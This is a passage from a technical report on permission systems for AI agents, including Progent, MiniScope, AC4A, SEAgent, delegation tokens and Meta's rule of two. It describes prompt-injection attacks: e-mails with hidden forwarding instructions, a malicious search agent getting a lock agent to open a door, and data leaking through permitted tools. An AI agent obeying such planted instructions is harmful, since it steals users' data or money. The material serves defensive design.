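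3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to that name. Progent accepts this change automatically.
4. One of the recent e-mails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this tricks the model into proposing permission to send e-mail, the change is another expansion and again needs approval.

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, to tell whether a policy change narrows or expands the agent's permissions. The solver searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing. Raising the refund limit from £40 to £45 is an expansion, because a £42 refund would now pass. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker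 has misled the model that writes the rules.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, while ASB has ten scenarios. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 1.0 per cent with Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The team reports that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, with at most a marginal loss when other models ran the agent. Agents completed fewer tasks with a simpler defence that removed whole tools before the task began, because it also blocked legitimate uses of those tools.

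In these tests, the team set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The main results therefore measure how well the model wrote the rules, not how well the approval step protects the agent. Rules written from the user's request and never updated reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 per cent. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. Three kinds of attack designed to manipulate the rule-writing model succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary attacks.

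The results exclude attacks that need only permitted calls. The team removed two AgentDojo tasks in which hidden text persuades the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel, because Progent is not meant to stop them. The retailer faces the same problem when a customer lies about a cracked kettle, since the £40 refund breaks no rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

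Progent also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. The refund assistant takes requests from strangers, so the retailer could not safely let a model write the rules from a customer's e-mail. The retailer could instead use Progent's generic policies, fixed rules that an organisation writes itself. If one of these forbids refunds above £50, no rule written for a particular task can override it.

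### MiniScope: the smallest set of OAuth scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates permissions from OAuth scopes rather than relying on a language model to choose them. OAuth scopes are the named groups of functions that a service lets a token use, such as read-only access to a calendar.

MiniScope first compares the functions that each scope permits. It places one scope below another in a hierarchy if the second permits all of the first's functions. This method ignores which data the functions reach. In Google Calendar, it treats the scope for reading public events and the scope for reading the user's own events as equivalent because they permit the same functions, although many users would want to know which one they were granting.

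The agent then submits its plan as a set of tool calls. A solver chooses the scopes that permit all of those calls at the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v

The variable x_v is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise. In the team's version, cost(v) is the number of functions that scope v permits. Every call in the plan must fall under at least one selected scope.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can grant more functions in total than a single broader scope would. Suppose the order system has one scope for look-ups and another for refunds, each with three functions and none in common. A third scope covers the look-up and the refund that the plan needs, plus two other functions. The two narrow scopes together grant six functions, while the third scope alone grants four. Such overlaps are common in practice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions fall under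 more than one scope.

MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope that the agent does not already have. The user can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse. MiniScope then checks each call and attaches the user's real credentials only if the call is permitted, much like the credential brokers described earlier. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an e-mail that contains an instruction to delete the e-mail afterwards. Deleting it requires a new permission, so the user sees an unexpected request and can refuse it.

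Zhu and colleagues tested the system with requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared the solver with language models asked to choose the narrowest permissions. Proprietary models found the best answer 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and open-source models 20 to 34 per cent. The solver also identified six existing connectors (ready-made links between agents and services) that had more access than they needed.

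MiniScope made agents 1 to 7 per cent slower. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18 to 60 per cent, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, people might start approving requests without reading them. The evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort rather than attack success or completed tasks, so its results cannot be compared with Progent's.

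Zhu and colleagues use "smallest" to mean the smallest set of permissions needed for the plan that the agent submits. If that plan searches by surname, MiniScope finds the least permission for a surname search and does not look for a less intrusive plan. It also cannot stop misuse within a scope. If the user has approved refunds, a hostile e-mail can still get the agent to refund a different order.

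### AC4A: permissions for data

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions by the data an agent may reach. Each permission combines an action, such as read or create, with a resource, such as June 2026 in a calendar. Resources form a tree, so permission for a year includes its months and days. The same permission applies whether the agent uses a calendar's programming interface or opens its website in a browser.

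In AC4A, the developer of each application supplies two functions. One converts a tool call into the permissions it requires. The other subtracts the permissions the user has granted and returns the rest. Suppose an agent asks for events from 28 June to 3 July, and the first function translates this into read access for June and July. If the user has granted read access only for June, the second function returns July and AC4A blocks the call. If the user has granted read access for the whole year, nothing remains and the call goes ahead.

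For websites, a configuration file links parts of each page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent may not use. The file needs regular maintenance because a page redesign can make it wrong. A mistake might block legitimate work or reveal something the user wanted to protect. Sharma and Grossman regard maintaining these mappings as the system's biggest practical limitation.

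Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A in two case studies. In the first, an agent played noughts and crosses but could not read or delete the history of earlier games without permission. In the second, an agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked it from reading July's events when it had permission only for June, from adding an event when it had read-only permission, and from reading card details without permission. These cases show that the mechanism works as designed on a few real services, but Sharma and Grossman did not measure attack rates or how many legitimate tasks the controls prevented.

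AC4A cannot yet easily express a spending limit. To allow purchases below $200, a developer would have to create a separate resource for them. Permissions also last until someone removes them. Until then, an agent that a user has allowed to change one appointment on Tuesday can also delete that day's other appointments.

| | Progent | MiniScope | AC4A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a permission covers | A tool and the values passed to it | A group of functions | Part of an application's data and an action |
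| Who proposes the permissions | A language model, the organisation or both | A solver, based on the agent's plan | The user, with a language model's help if wanted |
| Can it limit each refund to £50? | Yes | Only if the order system has a scope for small refunds | Not easily |
| What the evaluation measured | Attack success and completed tasks | Size of permissions, delay and user effort | Nothing numerical: two case studies |

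For the refund assistant, Progent's rules come closest to what the retailer needs. But they check only the values in a single call, so they cannot enforce a limit of 40 refunds a day. The retailer still needs to set that limit in the order system.

### Least privilege and least agency

Least privilege limits what an agent can reach. Limits on autonomy, sometimes called least agency, restrict what it can decide and do on its own. Suppose the retailer has two assistants that can each refund up to £50. One pays immediately, and the other prepares each payment for a clerk to release. If both accept a false claim, the retailer loses the first payment at once, but loses the second only if the clerk also misses the fraud. An agent can also have few permissions but a lot of autonomy, such as a read-only assistant that works unsupervised all night and decides which orders to open.

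In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) extends the idea to groups of agents and argues that reviewing one permission at a time misses what several agents can do together. For example, the refund assistant might be able to add notes to an order but not pay suppliers. If an accounts agent that pays suppliers reads those notes, the assistant may be able to influence the payments. An agent that approves other people's access also has power over data it cannot read itself.

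Parisel represents these relationships as a graph. One agent can influence another if it writes to a place that the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The graph includes a link only if the agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation, and the company sets that threshold. Two resources that share nothing below the level of the whole company have a basic distance of 1/2, and two that share a department one level down have a distance of 1/8. Sensitive data can double these distances. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes everything that the agents it can reach through these links can do.

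The result shows what might happen rather than what agents actually do, and Parisel illustrates it with a hypothetical company. A cautious threshold could link most of a company's agents, leaving little guidance on where to begin. The method still helps find connections that a list of the refund assistant's own permissions would not show, such as the notes that the accounts agent reads.

### Whether tight permissions make agents useless

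An agent is valuable partly because it can work out for itself how to reach a goal, and tight permissions may block methods that nobody foresaw. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that this tempts developers to give agents many tools and credentials at the start. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off between access and performance. If an assistant needs a clerk's help with every second e-mail, the retailer might reasonably decide not to use it.

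Available measurements suggest that precise restrictions can be tight without preventing agents from completing many of their tasks. Progent greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of legitimate work, while the defence that removed whole tools caused a greater loss. *SkillScope* reports that its restrictions cut actions beyond the user's task by about 89 per cent while agents could still complete legitimate tasks. But benchmarks favour this approach, because many of their tasks state a clear goal from which a model can work out the necessary permissions. An agent asked to investigate why sales have fallen would be much harder to restrict in advance.

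Refunds are a routine task, so the retailer has less to lose by limiting what the assistant can do. Suppose it receives 40 refund requests a day, and four exceed the assistant's £50 limit. If a clerk needs three minutes for each of the four, the limit adds 12 minutes of work a day but caps the retailer's daily refund losses at £2,000. When the assistant is refused permission to issue a refund, it can pass the request to a clerk and tell the customer to expect a delay.

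Poorly chosen restrictions can make security worse, because frustrated users look for ways around them. AC4A has a mode called "YOLO", in which a language model creates whatever permission the agent lacks and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a record of what the agent did, and they consider it suitable only for experiments or where that record is enough.

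For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging permission systems not only by the attacks they prevent but also by their wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users. The retailer can estimate wrongful refusals before launch by applying its proposed limits to last month's tickets. If the £50 limit would have blocked a third of legitimate refunds, the retailer could raise it to £80 and reduce the daily number of refunds to 25, which keeps the maximum daily loss at £2,000.

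## Acting for someone else: delegation and the confused deputy

The refund assistant acts for customers and staff who do not all have the same rights. Limiting the assistant's own access doesn't determine whose rights should apply to a particular request. Delegation means passing part of one principal's authority to another. The best-known way for it to go wrong, the confused deputy problem, is older than AI agents.

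### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute. They could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to.

The compiler stored statistics on how people used the programming language in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

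The problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, although nobody had stolen a credential and every check worked as designed. The user had lent it the right to write to the user's files, and Tymshare had given it the right to write in SYSX. When the compiler asked to open a file, it could not specify which right it was using, so the operating system accepted either. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

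The obvious fixes did not work. The compiler could have rejected file names outside the user's directory, but users sometimes had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have rejected the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare then added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

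Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, the unforgeable permissions described earlier. Instead of typing a file name, the user hands the compiler a capability for one file, and the compiler holds a separate capability for its statistics. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot hand one over. Hardy worked for a company that sold a capability-based operating system, but his argument can be checked without relying on its products. His solution does require narrow capabilities. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, points out that a capability covering several resources brings the problem back, because the requester must again name the resource separately from the permission.

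### A shared agent with more access than the person asking

Suppose the retailer lets staff ask the refund assistant questions in the workplace chat, and lets the assistant read payment histories to answer their questions. A warehouse packer is allowed to see what goes into each parcel, but not what customers have paid. She asks how much the buyer of order 48213 has spent this year. The assistant looks up the figure with its own token and tells her. The order system correctly authorized the assistant, but it has no information about the packer.

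The packer did not need to trick the model, and may have assumed that it would refuse to answer any question she was not entitled to ask. The program had been safe until the retailer gave it an extra permission, which is also how the fault arose at Tymshare.

The party asking can also be another agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a household system. A user installs a search agent from an outside supplier, with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The search agent cannot operate the lock, so it broadcasts the request to the other agents, and the smart-lock agent opens the door. An honest search agent can cause the same result if it reads a web page containing the instruction.

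### The intersection rule

A safer system would let an agent act for someone only when the person, the agent and the task all permit the action:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the set the agent may take, and T is the set the task allows. The effective authority, E, contains only the actions in all three sets. Suppose a clerk asks the refund assistant to deal with the cracked kettle.

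| | Orders it covers | Largest refund |
|---|---|---|
| What the clerk may do | Any order | £100 |
| What the assistant may do | Any order with an open ticket | £50 |
| What the task allows | Order 48213 | £40 |
| Effective authority | Order 48213 | £40 |

The same rule stops the packer from learning how much a customer has spent, because payment histories are not in her U. The rule is consistent with Zhou and Zhang's account, in which assigning a task passes on part of the user's authority and the organisation's policy sets an outer limit.

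When the assistant delegates part of its work, the next agent's authority must be a subset of E. If the assistant asks a parcel-tracking agent whether the kettle arrived, it can pass on permission to read the delivery status of order 48213, but not to read other orders. The tracking agent can narrow that permission further before passing it on, but cannot widen it.

Applied strictly, the intersection rule would have stopped Tymshare's compiler from keeping statistics, because its users had no right to write to the statistics file. An agent therefore needs a separate permission for its own housekeeping, such as writing to its activity log, that no user's request can redirect. The rule is also harder to apply to customers, because they have no accounts in the order system. The retailer has to define what a customer may ask for, such as a refund on her own recent orders, and then establish who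 she is, perhaps by sending her the login link mentioned earlier.

Agents that serve groups are harder still. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) says that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions. If a clerk asks the agent about a payment in a chat channel that the packer also reads, both see the answer. The agent can safely include only what everyone in the channel is allowed to see, which might be very little in a large channel. Replying privately to the clerk avoids the problem.

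### A token that identifies both the user and the agent

To apply the intersection rule, the order system or the server that issues its tokens must identify both the person making the request and the agent acting for them. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to do this, called token exchange. The exchange can produce a delegation token, which identifies both the clerk and the assistant, or an impersonation token, which leaves the order system unable to distinguish the assistant from the clerk. For the clerk's request, a delegation exchange would work as follows.

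1. The clerk logs in, and the assistant's program receives a token that identifies her.
2. The program sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token" and its own token as the "actor token". It also states that it wants to issue refunds at the order system.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this clerk. Her token may contain a field that lists who can.
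4. The server issues a new token, and the program presents it to the order system.

| Field in the new token | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The clerk |
| Actor | The refund assistant |
| Audience (where the token works) | The order system |
| Scope | Refunds |
| Expiry | One minute after issue |

The order system can now apply the limits of both the clerk and the refund assistant, and record both names. If the tracking agent later exchanges this token for one of its own, the tracking agent becomes the current actor, and the new token's actor field can also list the refund assistant as an earlier actor.

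The standard defines the format of the exchange but leaves most decisions to the authorization server. It doesn't require the server to calculate an intersection, so a badly configured server could issue a token with more access than the clerk has. Whether the result is delegation or impersonation also depends on the request, and sending only the clerk's token results in impersonation. A program can also request too much by accident. If it only needs to read orders and write mail, but requests "read" and "write" at both the order system and the mail service, it is requesting both rights at both services.

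### A token that its holder can narrow but not widen

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every step. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced, let a holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting anyone. They rely on a keyed fingerprint called an HMAC. Anyone with the key can compute a text's fingerprint, but the fingerprint doesn't reveal the key.

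Suppose the order system has a secret key, K, and gives the refund assistant a token with the fingerprint t₀. The assistant then adds two restrictions:

t₀ = HMAC(K, token number)

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "order 48213 only")

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "delivery status only")

Each fingerprint is the key for the next. The assistant sends the tracking agent the token number, the two restrictions and t₂, but not t₀ or t₁. When the tracking agent makes a request, the order system starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with t₂. To delete the second restriction, the tracking agent would need t₁, which it doesn't have and can't derive from t₂. It can add a restriction such as "until noon", because that only requires t₂. Adding "all orders" wouldn't widen its access, because a request must satisfy every restriction in the list.

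This construction prevents anyone from widening a token's permissions, but it does not make anyone narrow them, so a careless assistant can pass on its original token. A thief can also use a copied macaroon unless one of its restrictions ties it to a private key. The order system has to reject any restriction it does not understand. In a presentation on macaroons, Madden (2024) notes that they can carry OAuth's usual limits on scope, audience and expiry, but lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

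### When a restriction does not reach the service

A credential can be genuine and properly delegated but still too broad. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one recipient, Alice. The system records this policy correctly but then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service verifies the credential and would deliver the summary to Bob, or a different document to Alice, because it never received the two restrictions.

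Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the conversion should meet:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls would allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, so that "a message to this address" becomes "a message to Alice". The translated effects must all lie within ⟦P⟧, the set of effects the policy permits. If the policy permits messages only to Alice, a message to Bob lies outside this set. An implementation that blocks some permitted messages still meets the condition, but makes the agent less useful.

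The retailer can fix this by adding the missing restrictions to the mail service's checks, or by enforcing them before the request reaches the service. A small program in front of the mail service could compare each message with the approved recipient and a fingerprint of the approved text. This would stop a message to Bob, but it would also reject the summary if the agent corrected a spelling mistake after approval. For refunds, the order number and the £40 limit must reach the order system in the same way, because a scope called "refunds" contains neither.

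Checks on an agent's tool use require an accurate description of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list the data a tool may read or send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. If a contract omits an effect, a check based on that contract can miss a violation. A mail tool that begins forwarding copies to an outside service needs a new contract and perhaps a new approval, even if its name and inputs stay the same.

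### Two agents and one permitted purchase

Narrowing limits what each agent may do, but not what the agents can do in total. In Zhou and Zhang's second example, a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and gives each permission to buy one. Neither has more authority than the first agent had, yet together they can buy two items. Macaroons would not prevent this, because the order system can check the restrictions on each token and both purchases would satisfy them.

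The retailer would face the same problem if it ran ten copies of its refund assistant at Christmas and each copy applied the limit of 40 refunds a day separately. Together they could make 400 refunds of £50, raising the maximum daily loss from £2,000 to £20,000.

A shared counter is necessary but not sufficient. If the counter shows one purchase left and agents A and B both read it before either records a purchase, both purchases would appear to be allowed. The service therefore has to check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, called an atomic operation. If A's request comes first, the counter falls to zero before the service considers B's request, and the service refuses B's.

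Retries can also break the limit. If A's purchase times out, the shop may have completed it without A receiving the confirmation, and a second attempt could buy a second item. Programmers usually prevent this by attaching the same identifier to every attempt, so the shop can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang warn that this works less well for agents, because a model may respond to a timeout by changing the order, splitting it in two or trying another tool. The new request then lacks the old identifier. Until the shop confirms what happened, the system should keep the amount reserved and treat the item as possibly bought.

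A shared counter adds a dependency, since no agent can buy anything while the counter is unavailable. This seems acceptable for refunds, and the order system is a natural place for the counter because every refund already passes through it.

### What agent frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output. In their view, a well-governed system still prevents the agent from exceeding the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. They derive eight requirements from this standard and check which ones four widely used frameworks meet by default.

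| Requirement | For the refund assistant | Does MCP provide it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every token leads back to the person who granted the authority | Partly |
| Narrowing | The tracking agent cannot receive more than the assistant has | No |
| Tokens tied to their holder | A stolen token does not work elsewhere | Partly |
| Short lifetimes | Tokens soon expire | Yes |
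| Automatic key replacement | Old keys stop working | Partly |
| Revocation that spreads | Cancelling the assistant's token also cancels the tracking agent's | Partly |
| Tamper-evident records | The log shows the whole chain | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | The order system decides, whatever the model writes | Partly |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a real LangGraph program with a scripted agent in place of a model, and tool calls outside the task went ahead. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. The results apply to default settings in particular versions, and developers can add the missing controls. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

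The ratings also involve judgement. A second table in the same paper, which compares standards, differs from the first on three of the eight ratings. It rates MCP as having no key replacement, no revocation and partial records.

Dantuluri and Sundi's authorization program, which they tested with stolen tokens as described earlier, is a broker of about 160 lines of code. It issues a narrower token at each delegation and checks every tool call. It resisted eleven attacks on its design, including attempts to remove restrictions and to use a token derived from a cancelled one. Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could perform all of them with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker, exactly what the sub-agents' tasks required.

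The size of this reduction comes mostly from the set-up, because the simulation gave the sub-agents tiny tasks in a large system and the broker did what its rules specified. The stronger evidence is that the attacker's reach depended on the task, not on the size of the system. The broker took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision on a laptop, but a company would also have to run it, connect it to real tools and describe accurately what each tool does. The researchers have not yet tested it inside the four frameworks.

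The claim that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks holds only for misuse that falls outside the delegated task. If the assistant holds a token to refund order 48213 and a stranger persuades it to issue that refund, the broker will allow the payment. The eight requirements also do not include a shared limit, so a system could meet all of them and still buy two items instead of one.

### Following a request through several agents

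The broker checks the token an agent presents, while SEAgent, a system from Ji and colleagues, tracks where a request came from. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which individual programs cannot override central rules. It records each round of work as a graph that connects users, agents, tools and databases whenever information passes between them. Each tool has labels for properties such as how sensitive its action is, and agents have labels for whether their source is trusted.

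One SEAgent rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. In the smart-lock example, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool. SEAgent blocks the call because the search agent is unverified, even though the lock agent is allowed to open the door.

Ji and colleagues tested the system against hostile instructions on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They measured its effect on ordinary work with 214 tasks from a third benchmark, API-Bank. They compared it with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools in separate compartments.

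| | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |

SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, including those hidden in a database that the agent consulted. Those database attacks succeeded against the undefended agent 50 to 80 per cent of the time. SEAgent blocked two legitimate API-Bank tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which carried an "unfiltered" label, before trying to record health data or book an appointment. These tests ran SEAgent without its memory component, which carries information from one round to the next. In a separate test with memory switched on, average accuracy was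 68.3 per cent, against 73.0 per cent for the undefended agent. On two-tool tasks, it was 50.0 per cent against 74.4 per cent.

There is much less evidence on confused deputies than these numbers suggest. No large benchmark for such attacks existed, so the team tested the defence only on the smart-lock case. They also ran 60 travel and mortgage tasks with several agents, but with language models simulating the tools and the security rules switched off. SEAgent achieved similar or better results than an ordinary set-up, but these tests measured its overhead and usefulness without the protection.

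The results also depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a fail-safe default of denying access. A forgotten label or rule can therefore let an attack through.

The retailer could not adopt the team's rules unchanged. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered outside information to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Every refund begins with a customer's e-mail, so if the retailer labelled its tools accurately, the rule would block every refund. The retailer would need an exception for cases such as a logged-in customer requesting a refund on her own order.

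### Extending existing standards or replacing them

Most agents today pass a request through only a few steps, often within one company. Longer chains are harder to handle. Suppose the retailer's refund assistant asks the courier's agent about a missing parcel, and the courier's agent asks a local delivery firm's agent. The delivery firm does not know the clerk or the refund assistant, and may have no relationship with the retailer.

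Supporters of existing standards want to build on OAuth. South's paper says that it already works well when one organisation controls the systems and the user is present. It warns that if each vendor builds its own identity system, developers will have to build the same connection repeatedly, and there will be several security models, each with its own weaknesses. But it also says that OAuth may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or work alone for long periods, and that chains of agents lack a clear mechanism for narrowing permissions.

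Two proposals try to fill such gaps by extending OAuth. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the acting agent across several types of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six formats for recording a chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Both are drafts and could change or lapse before becoming standards.

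Bucci and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a service should require proof that a request is authorized. Most current systems instead identify who is making the request and then look up what that principal may do. Under their proposal, the courier's agent could present a chain of delegations, each narrower than the last, and the delivery firm would not need an account for the clerk. They consider identity a poor basis for controlling agents that may exist for only seconds and may be tricked by a prompt into revealing their keys.

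They also oppose bans on further delegation. If the courier's agent may not delegate, it can still share its credential with the delivery firm's agent or forward that agent's requests as its own. Either way, the log no longer shows who acted, and a shared credential may grant more than the one permission the delivery firm's agent needs. This objection is persuasive where the service cannot detect sharing, although tokens tied to a private key make sharing a credential harder, but not forwarding requests.

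Their draft concedes that capabilities, too, depend on secrets that an agent might reveal, and that existing services expect accounts and identities instead. Tracing responsibility along a chain of delegation is also of limited use if the last agent in it no longer exists.

The clearest technical disagreement is over how to treat the earlier links in the chain. Under RFC 8693, a service deciding on access must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, and prior actors are "informational only". Bucci and colleagues favour having the service verify every delegation before it accepts the request. If the retailer discovered that an attacker had taken over its refund assistant, a service following RFC 8693 could not refuse the tracking agent's token merely because the assistant appeared earlier in the chain. The authorization server would have to stop issuing such tokens and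 cancel those already in use. Checking every link avoids this dependence on the authorization server, but it takes more work and requires up-to-date information about cancelled delegations.

The two camps disagree less than their arguments suggest. Bucci and colleagues list OAuth 2.1 among the suitable technologies, and Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the necessary parts already exist but no standard combines them for agents. Neither side has measured its approach on long delegation chains across real companies. For the retailer's internal agents, token exchange with one well-configured authorization server should be enough. Before letting the courier's agent delegate further, the retailer would need to agree with the courier on how to express restrictions and who must enforce them.

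## Permitted actions that together leak data

The refund assistant is allowed to read order 48213 and to send mail from the refunds address. Suppose a stranger's e-mail persuades it to send him the customer's name, address and purchases. The order system checks the look-up and allows it. The mail service checks the message and allows it too, because the assistant's job includes writing to people outside the company. Neither service has information about the other's decision, so the stranger receives the record without the assistant exceeding its permissions.

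According to Zhou and Zhang, permission to open a document need not include permission to transmit it, so an agent needs a separate decision at each boundary the data crosses. Tighter permissions alone may not prevent these leaks. The attack on ChatGPT's Operator did not violate least privilege, and Christodorescu and colleagues class it partly as a failure to control the flow of information.

### Three conditions for a leak

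Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally.

The refund assistant has all three, because it reads orders, receives mail from strangers and sends replies. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft. Without private data, the attacker finds nothing worth stealing. Without untrusted content, the attacker's instructions never reach the model. Without a way to send data out, the data stays inside the company even if the model follows the instructions. A thief with a stolen token can still bypass the agent.

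Some of the ways an agent can leak data are easy to overlook. It can put stolen text in the address of a web page it requests, an image it loads or a link it produces for someone to click. A network allowlist blocks many of these routes, but not those that go through a permitted destination.

One connector can supply all three properties. In 2025, the official MCP server for GitHub let an agent read both private repositories and public issue reports, which anyone could write. The agent could then open pull requests (proposed code changes), which could carry private data to an attacker.

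Willison lists 17 such findings in products from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. No vendor can do this when a customer combines one company's mailbox tool with another's database tool, because neither company controls the combination.

### Meta's rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's conditions. It allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session: [A] it processes untrustworthy input, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it changes something or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, through a person's approval or another reliable check.

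Meta's version covers more than data theft. A fraudulent refund doesn't meet Willison's conditions because it sends no private data to anyone, but it changes the order system, so it counts under [C]. The retailer could comply with Meta's version in three ways.

| Property removed | How the refund assistant would work | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy input | It reads only forms that clerks fill in | A clerk copies hostile text into a form |
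| [B] Sensitive systems and private data | It answers general questions about returns and cannot open orders | A hostile e-mail makes it send a false answer |
| [C] Changes and external messages | It looks up orders and drafts replies, and a clerk sends them and pays refunds | The clerk approves a bad draft without reading it |

The last design suits the retailer best, but the assistant still opens private records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) discusses a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Requiring approval can stop the message, but it cannot undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or block another permitted route, such as a note in a log that outsiders can see. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent reads and what it sends.

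Meta does not present the rule as a complete defence. It does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning blindly. The rule also applies per session, so starting a new session helps only if nothing the attacker wrote carries over, for example in a saved summary.

### Giving up a tool during a task

Meta allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. For example, an agent could search the internet without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

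*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that one switch of this kind works for agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. When the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor must permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call. Hidden instructions then cannot make the agent's messages reveal anything that the same plan would not have revealed without them. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

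Withdrawing an agent's mail tool may come too late to prevent a leak. If the agent reads a hostile e-mail and then a secret before it loses the tool, it has time to send the secret. Even withdrawing the tool after the e-mail but before the secret might not be enough, because the agent's memory may hold private data from an earlier session.

Dongol compares each agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text, and counts only the leaks that the imaginary agent would not have caused. This test does not require noninterference, which means that outsiders learn nothing about private data. A calendar assistant that tells people when its owner is free would violate noninterference while doing exactly what the owner wants. A monitor that blocks every action would pass Dongol's test, so an organisation has to measure usefulness separately.

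The proof assumes that each injected instruction produces a single tool call and that the secrets do not affect when the model follows those instructions. It also excludes tools whose answers depend on the agent's query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The bigger obstacle for the refund assistant is a practical one, since its first action is to read a stranger's e-mail and it would immediately lose the tools for paying refunds and sending replies.

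### Why the model's own refusals are not enough

A retailer that wants to keep all three properties might rely on the model to ignore hostile text. Recent models ignore most of it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. They ran each model on 949 combinations of an ordinary task and a hidden instruction, with only the model's built-in defences.

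| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% |
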